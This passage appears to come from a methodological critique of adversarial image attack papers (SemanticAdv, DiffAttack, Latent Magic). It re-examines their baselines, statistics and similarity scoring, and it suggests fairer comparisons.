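The paper gives a margin of error of ±1.96% for all three percentages. This may be a mistake, since 1.96 is the standard multiplier for a 95% margin. The difference between SemanticAdv and CW is 8.9 points, with a margin of about 3.6 if the 2,620 judgements were divided evenly between them. The true margin is probably somewhat wider because the same 77 people made all the judgements, but SemanticAdv's advantage over CW is likely real.

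The workers did not see any images from MI-FGSM or M-DI²-FGSM, the baselines that came closest to SemanticAdv in transfer to the commercial services. The study therefore supports the claim that SemanticAdv's images look better than CW's, but it doesn't show how they compare with those of the other two attacks. The workers also did not judge whether the edited portrait still looked like the same person. If an edit made someone resemble the target, a human comparing the two photographs might also accept the match.

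To test adversarial training, Qiu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise ten people, using seven-step PGD with a budget of 8 levels. The network recognised 86.7% of unaltered test photographs. Its accuracy was 46.7% under 20-step PGD and 10% under SemanticAdv.

These percentages fit a test set of only 30 photographs, with 26, 14 and 3 correct answers. The gap between 14 and 3 is too large to put down to chance. But the network was trained on PGD images and not on SemanticAdv images, so the result mainly shows that this training does not protect against attribute edits. A two-by-two comparison would also need a network trained on SemanticAdv images.

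Another defence, which looks for inconsistencies in facial attributes, also did badly. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of normal images, it detected 8% of SemanticAdv's images and 12% of CW's. Both figures are close to the false-alarm rate, so the defence was practically useless against either attack, and its results can't help to rank them.

### DiffAttack in its own paper

DiffAttack, by Chen and colleagues, edits the latent of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. It runs the last 5 of 20 denoising steps backwards to obtain a slightly noisy latent, then adjusts the latent over 30 iterations to minimise

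L = 10 × L_attack + 10,000 × L_transfer + 100 × L_structure

- **L_attack** is the negative of the surrogate classifier's loss, so reducing it makes the classifier more likely to be wrong.
- **L_transfer** works on the diffusion model's attention maps, which link words to regions of the picture. It spreads the attention for the object's name evenly over the image, as if the diffusion model were a second classifier to be fooled.
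- **L_structure** keeps a different set of attention maps, which capture the layout, close to those of the unaltered picture.

Chen and colleagues compared DiffAttack with five pixel-wise attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs. Each baseline had a budget of 16 levels and took ten steps. The table shows the average accuracy of the other ten classifiers, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. S²I-FGSM randomly alters the picture's frequency content and averages 20 gradients per step. PI-FGSM here is the patch-wise version.

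| Surrogate | Strongest pixel-wise baseline | Accuracy under that baseline | Accuracy under DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | S²I-FGSM | 40.9% | 39.2% |
| VGG-19 | S²I-FGSM | 49.0% | 38.2% |
| MobileNet-v2 | MI-FGSM | 49.9% | 40.5% |
| Swin-B | PI-FGSM | 40.6% | 38.8% |
| ConvNeXt | S²I-FGSM | 20.5% | 22.2% |
| Inception v3 | PI-FGSM | 58.4% | 65.4% |

DiffAttack did best with four of the six surrogates, by a large margin with two of them and by less than two points with the other two. Its lead with the ResNet-50 surrogate also depends on the mix of victim models, and a test with more convolutional networks would have put S²I-FGSM first. S²I-FGSM reduced the average accuracy of the four convolutional networks to 19.6%, compared with 29.8% for DiffAttack. DiffAttack was stronger against the four transformers, where average accuracy fell to 46.8%, compared with 60.2% under S²I-FGSM.

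The strongest baseline also lacked momentum. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues added it, using VGG-19 as the surrogate:

| Attack | Average accuracy of the other models | FID |
|---|---|---|
| S²I-FGSM | 49.0% | 82.9 |
| S²I-FGSM with momentum | 31.4% | 100.0 |
| S²I-FGSM with momentum and random resizing | 26.2% | 104.5 |
| DiffAttack | 38.2% | 63.9 |
| DiffAttack without its structure controls | 25.5% | 96.2 |

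Adding momentum alone to the baseline turned DiffAttack's 11-point lead into a 7-point deficit. Combined baselines are reasonable, although Chen and colleagues consider it unfair to compare a single attack with a combination of several. Momentum is a standard part of transfer attacks, and DiffAttack itself combines a classifier loss with a loss on the diffusion model.

In the appendix, removing the controls that preserve the picture's structure made DiffAttack's FID similar to that of the combined attacks and restored its lead, by 0.7 points. This was a sensible attempt to match image quality, but FID is a poor guide to what people notice, and SCOOTER's viewers easily noticed DiffAttack's changes even with the controls in place. The appendix shows at most that DiffAttack and a well-equipped pixel-wise attack transfer about equally well at a similar FID.

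Chen and colleagues also tested how much the diffusion model contributed by removing it and optimising the pixels directly, with a budget of 16 levels and the same number of iterations. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the other models' accuracy was 74.5% under this pixel-wise attack and 66.5% when the attack worked on the latent. Adding L_transfer lowered it to 65.4%. Most of the gain over a plain iterative attack therefore came from working in the diffusion model's latent space, and trying to fool the diffusion model added about one point.

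The way the paper reports purification also favours DiffAttack. With Inception v3 as both surrogate and victim, DiffPure raised accuracy from 13.9% to 27.8% on DiffAttack's images and from 0% to 21.5% on PI-FGSM's. PI-FGSM was therefore the more successful attack on the defended model. Chen and colleagues instead compare the gains in accuracy, 13.9 points and 21.5 points, and treat DiffAttack's smaller gain as evidence of robustness to the defence.

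DiffAttack also used far more computation. It took 29.9 seconds and 14 gigabytes of memory per image on the researchers' graphics card. S²I-FGSM took 5.5 seconds and MI-FGSM 0.2 seconds, each with about 0.3 gigabytes.

### DiffAttack in a later benchmark

In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 48.2% for DiffAttack, which includes its 92.3% success on the ResNet-50 surrogate and its results on five defences. They say that DiffAttack's emphasis on imperceptibility reduces its success on other models, especially convolutional networks. Their success rates for DiffAttack are much lower than those in the original paper.

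Both studies use 1,000 images from the ImageNet-compatible dataset, resized to 224 × 224 pixels, with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Both run MI-FGSM for ten steps with a budget of 16 levels and count any misclassification as a success. Because the settings are similar, the MI-FGSM results can show whether the later test was harder for every attack or only for DiffAttack. The table gives success rates on the four types of victim model that appear in both studies.

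| Victim | MI-FGSM, Chen and colleagues | DiffAttack, Chen and colleagues | MI-FGSM, Wang and colleagues | DiffAttack, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v2 | 79.8% | 77.1% | 53.4% | 51.3% |
| Inception v3 | 71.1% | 69.0% | 37.4% | 47.1% |
| ViT | 32.7% | 51.2% | 14.5% | 30.7% |
| Swin | 33.0% | 56.2% | 28.1% | 47.1% |
| Average | 54.2% | 63.4% | 33.4% | 44.1% |

DiffAttack's average is 19 points lower in the later study and MI-FGSM's is 21 points lower, so DiffAttack's lead is similar in both studies, at 9 points in the first and 11 in the second. The most likely explanation is that the later study used different trained weights for the surrogate, the victims or both, which made transfer harder for every attack. The models may also differ in size, since some, such as Swin, come in several versions.

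This also helps explain why DiffAttack's success rate on MobileNet-v2 was 77.0% in Xue and colleagues' tables but 51.3% in the benchmark. The figure in the original paper was 77.1%, close to Xue and colleagues' result, and MI-FGSM's drop suggests that the benchmark's lower figure reflects models that are harder to attack. There is no sign that Wang and colleagues ran a weakened version of DiffAttack.

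The larger disagreement is about S²I-FGSM, which appears to be the attack that Wang and colleagues call SSM. They ran it with momentum, as they did most attacks that transform the input. On the four types of victim model that both studies tested, its average success was 64.7% without momentum in the original paper and 74.0% with momentum in the benchmark, even though the benchmark's models were harder for the other two attacks to fool. DiffAttack was about level with it in the original paper and 30 points behind in the benchmark. The original paper's appendix already showed the same reversal with VGG-19 as the surrogate.

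The papers also disagree on how DiffAttack compares with attacks that train a generator. Chen and colleagues found that DiffAttack transferred better than one of these, CDA, while Wang and colleagues report a much higher average for CDA (which they call CDTP) than for DiffAttack. Chen and colleagues limited CDA to 10 levels because 16 distorted the images badly, whereas the benchmark generally allows 16. The original comparison limited the visible change, and the later one better indicates CDA's strength at the budget other attacks receive. Neither shows which attack transfers better when the changes are equally visible.

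### Latent Magic and its scoring formula

The attack in Zheng's *Latent Magic* (2023) is simpler than DiffAttack. It uses only Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which compresses a picture into a latent and expands it again. The attack encodes a photograph, uses the classifier's gradient to change the latent over 30 iterations, and decodes the result. It skips the denoising steps, which Zheng argues can visibly alter a picture's content. Zheng left DiffAttack out of the comparison for this reason.

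Zheng used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers, three of which served as surrogates. The baselines were FGSM and 50-step PGD, both with a pixel budget of 10 levels, while the latent attack had no pixel limit. The next table shows the surrogate's accuracy separately from the average accuracy of the other three models.

| Surrogate | Surrogate, PGD | Surrogate, latent attack | Others, FGSM | Others, PGD | Others, latent attack |
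|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 1.1% | 2.0% | 57.8% | 53.3% | 39.9% |
| FocalNet | 1.9% | 3.0% | 60.8% | 56.8% | 41.0% |
| ViT-B | 0.3% | 0.2% | 62.7% | 75.1% | 67.0% |

On the surrogate, PGD was slightly stronger in two of three cases, but all the differences are too small to matter. On the other models, the latent attack beat PGD every time, but FGSM was strongest when ViT-B was the surrogate. Plain PGD is a weak transfer baseline, and the paper includes no attack with momentum or input transformations. The results therefore support the claim that the latent attack transfers better than PGD, but not Zheng's broader conclusion that latent perturbations transfer much better than pixel-wise ones.

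One of the printed averages also makes PGD look weaker than it was. The paper gives 53.97% as the average accuracy on PGD images made with ConvNeXt, but the four individual results average 40.25%. The latent attack's corresponding average is 30.42%, so its lead over PGD is about 10 points instead of the 24 implied by the printed figures.

A third measure gives the latent attack a much larger advantage. Zheng proposed the Similarity-Delta Measure (SDM), which rewards an attack for lowering accuracy and penalises it for making the picture less similar to the original. Leaving out two small constants and writing the score as a positive number, it is

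SDM = −log(1 − ΔA) / ΔS

ΔA and ΔS are the shares of the classifier's accuracy and the picture's structural similarity (SSIM) that the attack removes. The score includes a logarithm because each further gain in success reduces similarity more as the success rate approaches 100%. For images made on ConvNeXt, FocalNet and ViT-B, PGD scored 22.5, 14.8 and 21.7, while the latent attack scored 153.8, 149.8 and 225.3.

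Much of this gap could come from measuring ΔS from a different starting point for each attack. For PGD, ΔS is the drop in SSIM from a perfect score of 1. For the latent attack, it is the drop from the SSIM of an image that the autoencoder has compressed and rebuilt without any attack. The latent attack's ΔS therefore excludes the detail that the autoencoder loses.

Suppose PGD and the latent attack both remove 98% of the accuracy and leave pictures with an SSIM of 0.72. For PGD, ΔS is 0.28 and the score is 3.91 / 0.28, or 14. If the autoencoder alone reduces SSIM to 0.75, ΔS for the latent attack is (0.75 − 0.72) / 0.75, or 0.04, and the score is 98. The latent attack scores seven times higher, although both sets of pictures are equally similar to the original photographs as measured by SSIM.

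Zheng sensibly uses the rebuilt picture as the reference so that latent attacks with different autoencoders can be compared. He acknowledges that comparing these scores with those of pixel-wise attacks is not fair, but attributes this to pixel-wise attacks not being designed to preserve similarity. A simple way to make the comparison fairer would be to measure both attacks against the original photographs, or to run PGD on the rebuilt pictures and use those as the reference for both. Even then, SSIM tends to penalise pixel noise more than smooth changes, so the score would need support from human ratings.

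### When there is no original photograph

Some attacks generate an image from a class label or text prompt, so a pixel-wise attack has no photograph to start from. MI-FGSM can still serve as a baseline if the researcher first generates an ordinary image from the same label or prompt and the same starting noise, without the adversarial loss, and then runs MI-FGSM on that image. This comparison tests whether steering the generator fools more models than perturbing the pixels of its normal output.

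The victim model must classify the ordinary picture correctly, because generated pictures can confuse a classifier without any attack. If the semantic attack can generate ten pictures per instruction and keep the best, MI-FGSM should also start from ten ordinary pictures and keep the best result.

An L-infinity budget of 16/255 keeps MI-FGSM's image close to the ordinary picture, but it does not limit the steered generator, which may produce an entirely different scene. SSIM and LPIPS are of little use here because a different scene can fit the instruction equally well. People should judge whether each picture matches the instruction and how realistic it looks. A steered picture that no longer shows the requested object should count as a failure, even if every victim model gives it the wrong label.
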